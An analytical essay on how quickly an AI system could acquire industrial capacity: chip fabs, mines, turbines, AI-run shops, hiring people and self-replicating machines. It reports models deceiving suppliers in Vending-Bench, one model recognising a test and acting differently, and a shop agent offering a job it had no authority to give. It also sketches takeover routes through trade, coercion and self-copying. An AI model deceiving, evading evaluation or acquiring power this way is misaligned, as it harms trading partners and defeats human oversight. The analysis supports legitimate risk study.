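The machines are not wholly Chinese either. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* that the design SMIC has been testing uses projection lenses from Zeiss, which says it sells lithography optics only to ASML. An analyst quoted there says a prototype alone achieves nothing, because thousands of suppliers and customers have to coordinate. Huawei has taken on that coordination. The suppliers include makers of photoresist, and Chinese companies have less than 1% of the market for the kind that immersion machines need,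 according to James (2026) in *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV*.

China is much further behind in EUV. Reuters found that a secret laboratory in Shenzhen had completed a prototype in early 2025. It filled nearly a whole factory floor and produced EUV light but no chips. Former ASML engineers had built it, partly from components salvaged from old ASML machines. People close to the project said that copying the technology would have been nearly impossible without these engineers. About 100 recent graduates take parts apart and earn bonuses for reassembling them correctly. A camera over each desk records their work in an attempt to turn tacit knowledge into a record that others can use.

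The government wants the prototype to make working chips by 2028, but people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic. Commercial production would come later. In October 2026, Huawei executive Richard Yu confirmed that Chinese EUV machines were in development but gave no timetable, according to WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026). That month, a start-up demonstrated a light source with an output of just over 15 watts, compared with several hundred watts in ASML's production machines. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* estimates that it will take another three to five years to reach the market.

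ASML needed 18 years to get from a prototype to commercial chips. China will probably need less time, since it knows that the method works and has machines and people to learn from. But most of the evidence comes from unnamed sources. The weakest part of the Shenzhen machine is also its optics, the part China has found hardest to buy.

### Where the time went

| | TSMC in Arizona | Rapidus | SMIC |
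|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Announced May 2020 | Founded August 2022 | Ordered an EUV machine in 2018 and never received it |
| First production | Late 2024 (4 nm) | Due October 2027 to March 2028 (2 nm) | About 2021 (7 nm class) |
| Cost | $12 billion in the first plan, $265 billion now planned for the site | 2.6 trillion yen from the state so far | About $7 billion of investment in 2024, for all its fabs |
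| Yield | Slightly above Taiwan's in trials | Not public | About 40% for AI chips in early 2025 |
| Late 2026 | Profitable, with a second fab due in 2027 | Working transistors, trouble with memory | Density of a 2020 TSMC process |

Much of the delay in Arizona came from permitting and construction rather than chipmaking. TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, said in January 2025 that every step needed a permit and took at least twice as long as in Taiwan. Arizona had few rules for such a plant, so TSMC paid experts $35 million to help write 18,000 of them. It also had to bring in about half of its construction workers from Texas. An AI engineer could draft rules and permit applications in days and plan the construction better, but officials would still have to approve the plans and workers would still have to build the plant.

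Local suppliers were missing too. American sulphuric acid was so expensive that TSMC shipped its own from Taiwan to Los Angeles and trucked it to Phoenix, which cost money but did not stop production. An AI engineer could help an American chemical firm reach the necessary purity, but the firm would still need a reason to invest and time to build.

TSMC dealt with inexperience by moving people. It sent hundreds of American recruits to Taiwan for a year or more, and in 2024 about half of the 2,200 staff in Arizona were Taiwanese. An AI system could answer technicians' questions at any hour and might greatly reduce the need for visiting experts, but it would need TSMC's internal records, because chipmakers do not publish their process settings.

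A lack of know-how seems to have delayed TSMC least, since its yields were good almost from the start. Know-how matters more to Rapidus and SMIC, so an AI engineer could help them most. Suppose a fab needs eight rounds of experiments to reach a good yield, and each round takes 12 weeks to process wafers and two weeks to analyse the results. Instant analysis would cut the total from 112 weeks to 96. Choosing better experiments, so that four rounds were enough, would cut it to 56 without any faster analysis. These figures are only illustrative, because real fabs run experiments side by side and test some steps separately, but choosing better experiments would still save much more time than analysing the results faster.

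No engineer, human or artificial, could have given SMIC an EUV machine by reading about one. Lack of machines is a different kind of obstacle from the others, and foreign governments deliberately imposed it on SMIC. The comparison therefore overstates how hard copying would be without such interference. It also understates how hard it would be to start from scratch, since SMIC could still buy most of its equipment abroad and had been making simpler chips for two decades.

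### An AI lab short of chips

Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, is a test case for how useful information is when hardware is scarce. It employs capable researchers, can read what other laboratories publish and has its own models to build on. But it lacks free access to the best chips, so it has used Nvidia chips in data centres outside China. If it loses access to those chips entirely, it expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more, according to unnamed sources cited in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, November 2026).

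This forecast comes from Moonshot through an anonymous source, and what it describes has not fully happened. It may be too pessimistic, since laboratories short of chips have a strong reason to find ways to train models with less computing power. If it is right, though, losing hardware would halve Moonshot's pace even though its knowledge stayed the same. Moonshot could still use Chinese chips, including those that SMIC makes. An AI system trying to run more copies of itself would face a similar limit. It could copy its weights in minutes, but each copy would need chips from existing fabs or from new ones that take years to build.

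## How long does heavy industrial capacity take to build?

Chips need electricity, so to run more copies of itself, an AI system would also need more power stations, transformers and the copper mines that supply them. As of late 2026, these take years to build or buy. The lead time, from ordering equipment or starting a project to having it in use, can include both a decade of lawsuits and a few days while steel cools. A capable AI system could shorten some of these delays far more than others.

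### Thirty years with a known deposit

Manalo (2026), in *From Discovery to Delay*, examined 232 mining projects for the data company S&P Global and found an average of 16 years from discovery to production. The 203 mines already operating averaged 14 years. The other 29 have finished feasibility studies but have not opened, and they are expected to average nearly 30 years, about five times the figure for the 1990s.

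That comparison exaggerates the slowdown. Every operating mine in the sample was discovered after 1989, so one that opened in the 1990s cannot have taken longer than about ten years. The 29 unopened projects are in the sample partly because they are slow. The Oregon Group's *Average lead time almost 18 years for mines started in 2020–23* uses S&P data to make a fairer comparison. Mines that opened in 2020–23 had taken 17.9 years on average, against 12.7 for mines that opened 15 years earlier.

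Construction is a small part of the time needed to open a large mine. In a breakdown that the International Energy Agency (IEA) published in 2021, large mines took roughly 12 years for exploration and studies, nearly two for planning and finance, and between two and three to build. Opposition and permitting problems, which better geologists could have done little to resolve, have delayed the Resolution copper project in Arizona. Its owners have known about the deposit since 1995, but Native American tribes consider the site sacred, and federal agencies paused and withdrew permits. The project got its main federal environmental approval in March 2026, still lacks state permits, and may not produce copper until the mid-2030s.

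### Queues for a factory slot

Large power transformers, which raise or lower voltage, used to arrive 7 to 14 months after the order. Fayyaz (2026) reports in *24+ Month Lead Times* that they now take well over 24 months in most major markets, and some specialised units take 36 to 48. Winding copper around a steel core has not changed much since 2019, so a 30-month wait includes at least 16 months of queuing for a factory slot or for materials. The IEA's *Rising component prices and supply chain pressures* gives a wait of up to four years for large units, twice as long as in 2021.

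The queue for gas turbines is longer. GE Vernova (2026), the maker with the largest order book, told investors in July that it had 116 gigawatts (GW) of turbines under contract and was about to reach an output of 20 GW a year. At that rate, the contracts would take almost six years to fill. After delivery, a large turbine can need another 18 months at the site before it is ready to run. Lead times at Siemens Energy are three years or more, according to Penrod (2026) in *Siemens’ gas turbine backlog nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing*. An executive at Mitsubishi Power told S&P Global that delivery times in the industry had reached five years.

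Turbine makers in turn wait for heavy forgings, large pieces of steel that a press squeezes into shape. GE Vernova expects the castings and forgings for its 2028 expansion to arrive in 2027. Only a handful of companies have presses big enough for the largest pieces of a reactor vessel, and a vessel usually takes three years or more to make. Heating and cooling the steel takes up little of that time. Heat takes roughly L²/α to leave a block of steel, where L is the distance from the centre to the surface and α, the rate at which heat spreads, is about 6 square millimetres a second in hot steel. For a block two metres thick, L is one metre and the heat takes about two days to leave. Repeated heat treatments add weeks, but most of the time goes on welding, machining, inspection and waiting for the press.

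Rystad Energy's *Demand surges, supply strains* (2026) reports queues of five to seven years for grid connections in key markets. Power lines can take much longer. SunZia's developers spent about 17 years getting approvals for a line from New Mexico to Arizona that they expected to build in under three. The IEA still considers permitting the main cause of delay in transmission projects, ahead of equipment shortages.

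The last column of this table gives rough estimates from past projects of how long the work takes without the queues and disputes:

| | Wait in 2025–26 | What takes most of the time | The work itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| New mine | 16 years on average from discovery | Exploration, studies, permits, lawsuits | 2–3 years of construction |
| Large power transformer | 2–4 years | Queue for a slot and materials | 7–14 months |
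| Large gas turbine | 3–6 years, then up to 18 months on site | Queue for a slot | 1–2 years, then work on site |
| Nuclear reactor, from first concrete | 5–6 years in China, 10 or more in recent American and French projects | Rework, design changes, inexperienced crews | About 4 years in 1990s Japan |
| Grid connection | 5–7 years in key markets | Studies, permits, upgrades elsewhere on the grid | 1–3 years |
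| Heavy forging | 1 year or more for turbines, 3 or more for reactor vessels | Few presses, machining, inspection | Weeks to months of pressing and heat treatment |

### The longest chain of tasks

A project can finish no sooner than its longest chain of dependent tasks, which engineers call the critical path. Suppose a company has permits for a data centre. The building takes 12 months, the transformer takes 30 months to arrive, and installing and testing it takes three more. If work on both starts at once, the project takes:

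max(12, 30) + 3 = 33 months

Halving the construction time to six months would not shorten the total, because the finished building would stand empty until the transformer arrived. A second supplier who can deliver a transformer in 16 months would cut the total to 19 months. Faster construction would help only if the transformer arrived in less than 12 months.

Planning matters as much as a second supplier. Suppose the company still needs permits, which take 18 months, and orders the transformer only when they arrive. The total is then 18 + 30 + 3 = 51 months. If it orders the transformer on the first day, the permits and the building together take 30 months, the same as the transformer, and the total falls back to 33. This saves 18 months, but the company risks losing its deposit if the permits are refused.

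### What the record builders started with

Tesla counted 168 working days between receiving permits for its Shanghai factory and finishing it in 2019. That count leaves out the time spent getting the permits, which local officials had handled unusually fast. State-owned banks lent much of the money. Tesla had already spent a difficult year learning to mass-produce the same car in California, and the first Shanghai cars contained many imported parts. Shanghai had experienced building firms and one of the world's largest car industries nearby.

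Elon Musk's AI company xAI got its first Colossus data centre, with 100,000 Nvidia chips, running in Memphis in 122 days in 2024. It avoided most of the steps that determine how long such a project takes. It moved into an empty appliance factory instead of putting up a building. The grid could supply only a small part of the power at first, so xAI brought in gas turbines on trailers. It ran them without air-pollution permits, arguing that temporary machines were exempt, and the county issued a permit for 15 of them only in July 2025. The chips came from an existing factory in Taiwan.

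During the Second World War, American shipyards cut the average time to build a Liberty ship, a simple cargo vessel, from about 230 days to about 42. As a publicity stunt, one yard assembled a ship from prefabricated sections in under five days. The yards could hire from a workforce in which about one person in seven had been unemployed in 1940, and they bought steel from mills that the Depression had left underused. The designers chose an old-fashioned steam engine because the navy needed all the turbines and gears that industry could make.

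American aircraft production rose from about 6,000 in 1940 to 96,000 in 1944, doubling every year on average. British and French orders had already paid for some of the expansion before America entered the war. The government then stopped civilian car production in February 1942 and allocated steel, copper and aluminium. Even so, Ford took about three years after breaking ground on its huge Willow Run plant in 1941 to reach one bomber an hour. Aircraft production grew so quickly partly because other industries grew more slowly, and American industrial output as a whole only a little more than doubled between 1939 and 1943.

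China's reactors are the best recent example of fast construction that a country can repeat. Zhangzhou 1 went from first concrete in October 2019 to commercial operation in January 2025, a little over five years, while Vogtle 3 in the American state of Georgia took more than ten. But China's first reactor of the type used at Vogtle, an unfamiliar design, also took over nine years. The Chinese government has since approved about ten reactors a year, so crews move from one site to the next and forges have steady orders. State banks also lend cheaply. No single builder could have started with these advantages, but an AI system with a memory of every earlier project might preserve crews' experience between projects.

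### Paying for factories that may stand idle

Manufacturers are wary of building more factories, even though buyers will wait six years for a turbine, because they remember having too much capacity. In 2017 Siemens estimated that the world's manufacturers could make about 400 large gas turbines a year, while demand was about 110. Siemens and General Electric announced almost 19,000 job cuts within weeks of each other, mostly in their power businesses.

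Manufacturers can have good reason not to expand even in a boom. A turbine factory might cost $600 million and earn $100 million a year for as long as demand is high. If the boom lasts ten years after the factory opens, it earns $1 billion, but if the boom lasts three, it earns only $300 million. Ignoring interest, the owner needs at least a 43% chance of the longer boom to break even on average. If customers contribute $200 million that the owner keeps either way, the required chance falls to 14%. An established firm has another reason not to expand, because extra output would lower the price of everything else it sells.

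Customers' deposits have changed manufacturers' plans. In October 2025, according to Utility Dive, GE Vernova's chief executive, Scott Strazik, saw no justification for going beyond 20 GW a year. Nine months later the company was planning for 30 GW in 2030, with down payments covering the cost. It intends to fit more machines into its existing factories, and it started hiring workers a year early so they could train beside experienced staff.

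An executive at the transformer maker Hitachi Energy says in pv magazine's *Global energy transition hits a hardware bottleneck* (2026) that the specialised factory equipment needed to expand production takes two to four years to obtain. The special steel for the cores is also hard to get, and new engineers need training because many transformers are made to individual designs.

### Orders and prices by late 2026

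The AI boom added to already rising demand from ordinary electricity users. Turbine orders rose 70% in 2025, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie put them at 110 GW, compared with manufacturing capacity of 60 to 70 GW, according to EconoTimes' *Data Center Developers Seek Used Turbines as Orders Outstrip Capacity* (2026). Data-centre developers have begun looking for second-hand turbines.

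GE Vernova's gas turbine contracts had grown to 122 GW by October, and it had begun to sell delivery slots for 2032. *AI Data Centers Have Driven Gas Turbine Prices Up 50%* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that the company's chief executive, Scott Strazik, expects its 2026 orders to cost about 50% more per kilowatt than those of 2025. The headline overstates AI's role, because only about a fifth of GE Vernova's gas customers are buying for data centres. Most of the rest are utilities, although some of them need the turbines to supply data centres. *Elevated demand for gas turbines could persist through 2035* (Penrod, 2026) reports that Siemens Energy had a total backlog of €164 billion and thought demand could stay high until 2035.

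High prices are slowly attracting supply. Patel (2026) reports in *Ansaldo Returns to U.S. Gas Turbine Market* that the Italian gas turbine maker has returned to the American market. The transformer shortage may already have peaked. In its *Grid Equipment Market Outlook*, Rystad Energy expects new factories with a capacity of nearly 200 gigavolt-amperes (a measure of how much power transformers can handle) to open in 2026. Rystad also found that waits and prices have largely stopped rising, according to Power Peak Digest.

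### Which delays could a capable machine remove?

Better planning would remove the delays that occur when tasks that could run at the same time are done one after another. This is the easiest way to save time, and the one an AI system could use soonest, because it mostly takes foresight and paperwork. It would not shorten the longest single step on the critical path.

Buyers can pay to move forward in the queue, and Siemens Energy's customers already pay extra for speed. But when factories are full, moving one buyer forward delays another. An AI company could get ten turbines early this way, but to get ten times the world's annual output, it would have to pay for new factories and wait for their equipment.

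Robots working day and night could put in 168 hours a week, about 3.4 times the 50 or so that a building crew works. A 12-month job that depended only on labour would take less than four months. Robots could also copy a trained worker's skill instead of spending a year learning it. The gain would be smaller in factories that already run several shifts. Concrete would still need about a week to reach two-thirds of its standard 28-day strength.

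Political force could save the most time on mines and power lines, where the delays come largely from people's objections. A government that overrode those objections could start work on the Resolution copper mine immediately. It would still have to sink shafts to a deposit a kilometre down, and it might face the kind of protest that led Ecuador to cancel the Loma Larga gold mine in 2025, four months after licensing it. An AI system without a government behind it would not have the power to override objections.

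If all four worked together, most of the waits in the table would probably shrink towards its last column, and robot labour could push some below that. It would still take time to build the machines that make other machines, and to find the faults when they first run. In 1950 the United States Air Force began paying for giant presses to forge aircraft parts, partly because Soviet troops had carried off the largest German one. The biggest American presses didn't start work until 1955, even though the state had removed any doubt about demand. Better engineering would shorten such a project, but the press would still have to be built before it could forge a part, and the part forged before anyone could machine it.

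A clever planner would look for a design that avoids the slowest component to obtain, as the designers of the Liberty ship did when they gave up on turbines. GE Vernova already sells smaller turbines, based on jet engines, for customers to use while they wait for large ones. These can be running about six months after delivery. Solar panels and batteries avoid the wait for turbines. Builders can often put up a solar farm in about a year, and Chinese factories can make far more panels than the world currently installs.

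## Could AI systems use the industry that people already run?

A buyer with enough money can use the world's machines, trained workers and courts without recreating them. Apple sells more than 200 million iPhones a year, and other companies' factories assemble them. An AI system could likewise get a solar farm by ordering panels from a Chinese factory, hiring a crew to install them and paying the grid company for a connection, as any developer does.

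### Money, an account and a signature

To trade as a firm does, an AI system needs money, a way to pay, and suppliers and workers who will deal with it. It also needs legal standing, or the help of a person or company that has it. Contract law is the smallest obstacle. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which almost every American state has adopted, two computer programs can make a valid contract even if no human looks at the terms. The contract binds the people or companies that use the programs. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia made Air Canada pay for wrong advice from the chatbot on its website, rejecting the airline's argument that it was not liable.

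As of 2026, no major legal system lets an AI system own property, employ people or sue in its own name, and Idaho and Utah have passed laws against treating one as a legal person. Banks must find out which person or company stands behind each account, so an AI agent has to spend from someone else's account. Giving an agent that access is now technically easy. In 2025, Visa and Mastercard announced services that let agents pay with a customer's card, within limits the customer sets. In September 2026, Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents by having them run businesses, released a platform called Pion. According to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), it gives agents email, a phone, a browser and banking.

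Liability is less settled. Emrah Karakaya, an industrial economist at Stockholm's KTH Royal Institute of Technology, asks who would be to blame if an AI-run café poisoned a customer. The customer could presumably sue the company that owns the café, but it is harder to predict how courts would divide the loss between that company and the model's developer. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of AI agents, lists open questions that include who is liable for an agent's unlawful or dangerous instructions, how to set wages, and whether people can give informed consent to work for software.

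### A shop in an office lunchroom

In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs had versions of the Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic reported in June 2025 that the shop lost money in the first phase. The AI charged $3 for Coke Zero even though staff could take it free from a fridge beside the shop, and customers talked it into discounts and giveaways.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models and better tools, including software to track customers and stock, and a browser for comparing suppliers. Two more agents joined, a chief executive and a merchandise designer. Loss-making weeks became rare. Anthropic thinks one of the most useful changes was making the shopkeeper follow a procedure of checking a product's cost and delivery time before quoting a price. The AI chief executive helped less. It approved requests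 for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, perhaps because it ran on the same model as the shopkeeper and had the same weaknesses.

The agents still needed people to correct their mistakes and do some of the work. They were ready to fix the price of a large January delivery of onions until an employee pointed out that a 1958 law forbids such contracts. After a report of shoplifting, the shopkeeper agent offered an employee $10 an hour to act as a guard, although it had no authority to hire anyone and the wage was below California's minimum. It also had no access to payments, so a person had to approve each purchase, and people stocked the shelves. The profits were partly due to Anthropic's staff growing tired of pressing for discounts. According to Slashdot, reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* who tried the system manipulated it into giving away its entire stock.

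### Simulated profits and real losses

Newer models earn a good deal in simulation. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* gives a model $500 and a vending machine to run for a simulated year, then measures how much money it has. Some of the suppliers cheat or go out of business, and customers demand refunds. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026), GPT-6 Astra led with an average of $15,515, followed by GPT-6 Sol with $14,428. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000, roughly four times GPT-6 Astra's average.

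Even these scores may overstate the models' abilities. All three models that Andon Labs tested in September deceived suppliers. Claude Opus 5.5 invented price histories, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 concealed duplicate shipments. A real supplier could sue, or demand cash in advance next time.

Claude Fable 5.2 came 12th in a vending-machine test, in a result published in November, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). The model recognised the test, recalled details from the paper about it, and suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap. It placed orders too small for wholesale prices and bargained weakly. Its low rank may therefore reflect how it behaves in a test more than how it would run a business.

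Andon Labs also opened two real shops in April 2026. For the one in San Francisco, Andon Market, it signed a three-year lease and gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and the goal of making a profit. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that Luna advertised jobs, interviewed applicants and hired staff. But it forgot to schedule anyone for opening day, according to SFist (2026). Luna later dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reports that Luna had forgotten the attendance policy it wrote.

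By September the $100,000 had shrunk to $60,000, and revenue was far below the cost of running the AI. The clerk told *IEEE Spectrum*, as quoted by Slashdot, that it was almost as if he ran the store while an AI kept a checklist. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post in the name of the store's AI, Luna, claims that Luna makes dozens of decisions a day, most without human input, but a visiting SFGate reporter wrote that people still had to approve its decisions. Legally, Luna clearly depends on Andon Labs, which employs the two full-time workers (Fortune, 2026). Luna told Sherwood News that it also takes payments and manages staff records through systems that Andon Labs maintains.

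Mona, an agent built on Google's Gemini model, runs the second shop, a café in Stockholm. It arranged electricity and internet, obtained a permit for outdoor seating and opened accounts with wholesalers. Then it bought 3,000 rubber gloves and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used (Landymore 2026, *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*). Andon Labs blamed the model's limited working memory, which made the agent forget earlier orders. In November the café was still losing money. The café made fewer than ten sales on most days, and the AI often cost as much to run as the café took in (Tuutti 2026, *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit*).

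Small shops often fail under human managers too, and Andon Labs did not expect the San Francisco shop to make much money. Its profits matter less to the question of access to industry than the fact that the agents got permits, suppliers, utilities and staff. The agents forgot what they had ordered and chose things people didn't want to buy. Better models should fix the memory problem fairly soon, though judgement may take longer. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models Epoch AI tried on its own office work met the standard it expects of an employee.

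### Half a million people for hire

Software agents can hire people for single physical tasks instead of employing permanent staff. RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets agents post tasks and pay people to do them. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026) reports that the site claimed 539,000 registered workers in over 100 countries within two weeks of opening, and that it holds payments in escrow until the job is finished.

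Registering takes almost no effort, so the total shows willingness more than work done. In Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026), the reporter earned nothing. Landes reports in *Rent-a-Human* that researchers doing an early count could find only 83 visible profiles, and that 30 people applied to collect a parcel for $40 but nobody had completed the job. Rentahuman has since described live projects, including data collection for robotics companies and a laundromat with an AI manager. At least in its first weeks, the site seems to have had far more willing workers than jobs offered by software.

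### Could better direction raise output tenfold?

If AI systems managed work well, they could increase what existing industry produces as well as buy from it. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, proposes that very fast physical growth would begin this way, before automated factories take over. In this first stage, people still do the physical work while AI systems plan it, watch it through phone cameras and other sensors, and advise each worker in real time. Davidson and Hadshar estimate the gain as follows:

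2 (more productive workers) × 3 (better-run organisations) × 2 (more manual workers) = 12

They round this to "about 10X" and call their methods rough. The stage needs no new robots, so they think it could come quickly if people and regulators adapt.

The factor for workers comes from studies in which the best people in a firm produced 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average. AI advice would have to make the average worker as good as the best to gain that much, and so far it has done less. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond found that AI suggestions helped call-centre staff solve about 15% more problems an hour, with the largest gains among beginners. Physical work may benefit more. In *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026), two teams of Anthropic employees with no expertise in robotics tried to operate a robot dog, and the team with Claude got more done,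 and faster. The biology trial with novices gave an uncertain estimate of 1.4 times. But advice cannot make a worker stronger, and on an assembly line the belt sets the pace.

The factor of three for organisations assumes that every firm could match the best, which produce about three times as much as the average. Part of that lead comes from better machines, stronger brands or better workers, and the workers' contribution is already in the first factor. The economist Chad Syverson compared American factories within the same industry and found that one at the 90th percentile for productivity got about 1.9 times as much output from the same inputs as one at the 10th. A factory proportionally midway between them would get about 1.4 times as much output (√1.9) if it caught up with the better one. Chang-Tai Hsieh and Peter Klenow found gaps of more than five to one in China and India, which would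 allow a gain of more than 2.2 times. Consultants achieved much smaller gains in the Indian weaving firms, but an AI manager could keep improving a plant for much longer than the consultants did.

The United States has enough workers for the third factor. About 35 million of its roughly 155 million employees work in production, construction, repair, transport and farming, and doubling that number would take less than a third of the rest. Office workers who had lost their jobs to AI might have to take these jobs, though they would need training and some could not do heavy work. Governments could also order people into these jobs, which may be one reason why Davidson and William MacAskill, in Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, discuss whether authoritarian states would have an advantage.

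Twice as many workers would not produce twice as much with the same machines. In Hall and Jones's production function, where capital's share is one third, doubling labour alone raises output by a factor of 2^(2/3), or about 1.6. If better organisation multiplies the output of labour and machines alike, Forethought's own factors then give:

(2 × 2)^(2/3) × 3 ≈ 7.6

With 1.4 for workers and 1.4 for organisations, the result is (1.4 × 2)^(2/3) × 1.4, or about 2.8. Night shifts would raise this, because many machines stand idle for most of the day, while shortages of ore, electricity or transformers would lower it. Still, a factor of three would be more than American industry as a whole achieved in its wartime expansion.

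### A share of what society makes

Any such gain would go first to whoever owns the factories. An AI system that bought access would get only what it paid for, so Grace expects trade to give it only a share of society's technology. The world produces about $115 trillion of goods and services a year, so a buyer spending $100 billion a year could buy less than a thousandth of that output. If the buyer's income grew by 50% a year while the world economy grew by 3%, that income would take almost 13 years to reach a tenth of world output. Large orders would also push prices up, as they have for gas turbines.

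A small share can still matter, because only a handful of countries spend more than $100 billion a year on their armed forces. But arms makers need government permission to export a fighter jet, so a buyer with enough money may still be unable to buy one.

Access through trade also lasts only as long as the other side continues to trade. The owner of an AI system can close its accounts, workers can strike and a state can forbid sales, as the Netherlands did when it kept an EUV machine from SMIC. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves, Visa and Mastercard suspended their services in Russia, and hundreds of foreign companies left. The Russian economy shrank by only one or two per cent that year and then grew again. But Russia had its own factories, oil that other countries wanted and governments willing to go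 on trading with it, none of which an AI system running in rented data centres has.

An AI system might also be protected because people would lose money if they stopped trading with it. Once a factory's scheduling, purchasing and maintenance depend on an AI system, switching it off would stop production until the owners found a replacement. Competitors that kept using AI would take their customers in the meantime. A ban would therefore be easiest to impose early, when few firms depend on AI managers, but governments may see the least need for one then.

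### What conquerors got from factories

The other way to use industry that somebody else built is by force. In *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996), the political scientist Peter Liberman studied occupations of industrial societies, including German rule in western Europe and the Soviet empire in eastern Europe. He concluded that a ruthless occupier could profit from a modern economy, although many people had argued that such economies were useless to a conqueror because they depend on willing workers.

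France is Liberman's strongest case. Its payments to Germany were more than a third of French output in 1941 and 1942, and about half in 1943. By then output was around 40% below its pre-war level, so Germany was getting roughly 30% of pre-war output. Germany did this with only a few thousand of its own police in the country, because French officials, police and managers did most of the work. Liberman explains that a rich society has more to take beyond what its people need to survive. Railways, telephones and ration cards help a small force control a large population. Resistance is also hard to organise, because each resister bears the risk alone while everyone shares the benefit.

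Cooperation was harder to get in the Ruhr, Germany's main coal region, when French and Belgian troops occupied it in January 1923 to collect reparations. Miners and railwaymen refused to work for them, and the German government printed money to pay the strikers. Coal deliveries collapsed, but so did the German currency. The government gave up in September, and the occupation eventually covered its costs.

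Stephen Brooks, also a political scientist, argues that conquest has become less profitable since most of Liberman's cases. In a 1999 article and in *Producing Security* (2005), he points out that companies now spread the production of complex goods over many countries, so a conqueror captures only part of the supply chain. Advanced economies also depend on skilled people, who can emigrate or stop inventing things, and on foreign investors, who can take their money elsewhere. Brooks limits the argument to the most advanced economies and thinks conquest could still be profitable in poorer ones.

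Mark Liu, then the chairman of TSMC, made a similar point in 2022. He said an invasion would leave the company's factories unable to operate, because they depend on constant contact with suppliers in Europe, Japan and the United States. He had an obvious interest in discouraging an invasion, but SMIC's difficulties without ASML's machines support his claim. Russia had similar trouble after its troops captured Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear power station, the largest in Europe, in March 2022. The reactors stopped supplying the grid that September, and Russia got no electricity from them for at least three years. Many of the staff had left and fighting kept cutting the power lines, so damage from the war accounts for much of this.

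Liberman's findings carry over to AI only in part. The Germans in France had an army to make their threats believable and factories at home to supply it. An AI system without soldiers or armed machines would need people to make threats for it. If it had such people, cheap surveillance could make resistance even harder to organise than it was in France. But Germany needed French industry only for the length of a war, and French output fell every year of the occupation. An AI system that depended on captured industry for decades could not let it decline like that.

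A capable AI could replace many of the engineers who fled, so Brooks's point about skilled people would be much weaker against it. His point about scattered production would still apply, because an AI system that controlled every chip factory in Taiwan would need photoresist from Japan and spare parts from the Netherlands, and the people who make them could stop shipping them.

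## How small a seed could regrow an industrial economy?

An AI system that could make its own photoresist and spare parts would not depend on foreign suppliers for them. It could build this capacity from a seed, a small set of machines that can make more machines, including copies of themselves. It would not need to duplicate the world's factories one by one. Engineers have mostly studied such seeds for use on the Moon, where there are no suppliers.

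### A description, a builder and a copier

An old objection says that no machine can copy itself. It would need a complete description of itself, but the description is part of the machine, so it would also need a description of the description, and so on for ever. John von Neumann (1951), in *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, found a way out. His machine has a builder, A, which makes whatever a description specifies, a copier, B, which duplicates any description, and a controller, C, which switches them on in turn. Call the three together D, and let I be a description of D. The machine then works as follows:

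1. C sets A to work, and A follows I to build a new D.
2. C sets B to work, and B copies I without interpreting it.
3. C inserts the copy into the new D and releases it.

The machine uses the description once as instructions and once as an object to copy, so the description doesn't have to describe itself. Von Neumann compared the description to a gene, and biologists later found that cells do much the same with DNA. He also pointed out that the description can include an extra product, so that the machine makes something useful as well as a copy of itself. *From Idea to Reality*, a history of such machines, calls this kind a "maker-replicator".

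Only the instructions (I) in von Neumann's design are information. A machine that had read everything might be able to write them, but nothing would be made without a builder. The builder also needs parts, which von Neumann assumed were already available. His machine sits in a reservoir where about a dozen kinds of ready-made part float in large numbers.

How hard it is for a machine to copy itself therefore depends on the parts it starts with. A robot that only has to push a fuse into an otherwise finished robot has copied itself in a trivial sense. A recent demonstration is closer to that case than to a factory that copies itself. In *Robotic Budding*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) built robots from identical modules, each with two motorised joints and a magnetic connector. A three-module robot and a five-module robot each picked up spare modules, assembled a second robot like itself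 and separated from it. A person steered them throughout, and the modules came with their motors already installed.

Von Neumann thought that machines above a certain level of complexity could make others that were no simpler or cruder than themselves. Some people have argued that no machine can do this, but workshop practice supports him. Nineteenth-century engineers made very flat metal plates by scraping three rough ones against each other in turn, without a flat one to copy.

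### A hundred tonnes on the Moon

NASA's *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982) reports a ten-week study in the summer of 1980 that tried to design a seed that could grow without a supply of ready-made parts. A spacecraft would land 100 tonnes of equipment on the Moon. Robots would use focused sunlight to melt the soil into paving slabs, then dig up more soil and carry it to a chemical plant, which would extract the useful elements with acid. Other machines would cast and cut parts, make electronics and assemble everything under a roof of solar cells. The seed would take a year to set up, cover a disc 120 metres across and use 1.7 megawatts. It would then make 100 tonnes of its own components every year.

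After ten yearly doublings, one seed would become 1,024, together making 102,400 tonnes a year. NASA also gives a much higher figure of about a million tonnes a year after ten years, including the setup year. That assumes all the existing machines work together on each new unit, which starts helping as soon as it is finished. Output then multiplies by about 2.7 each year instead of doubling.

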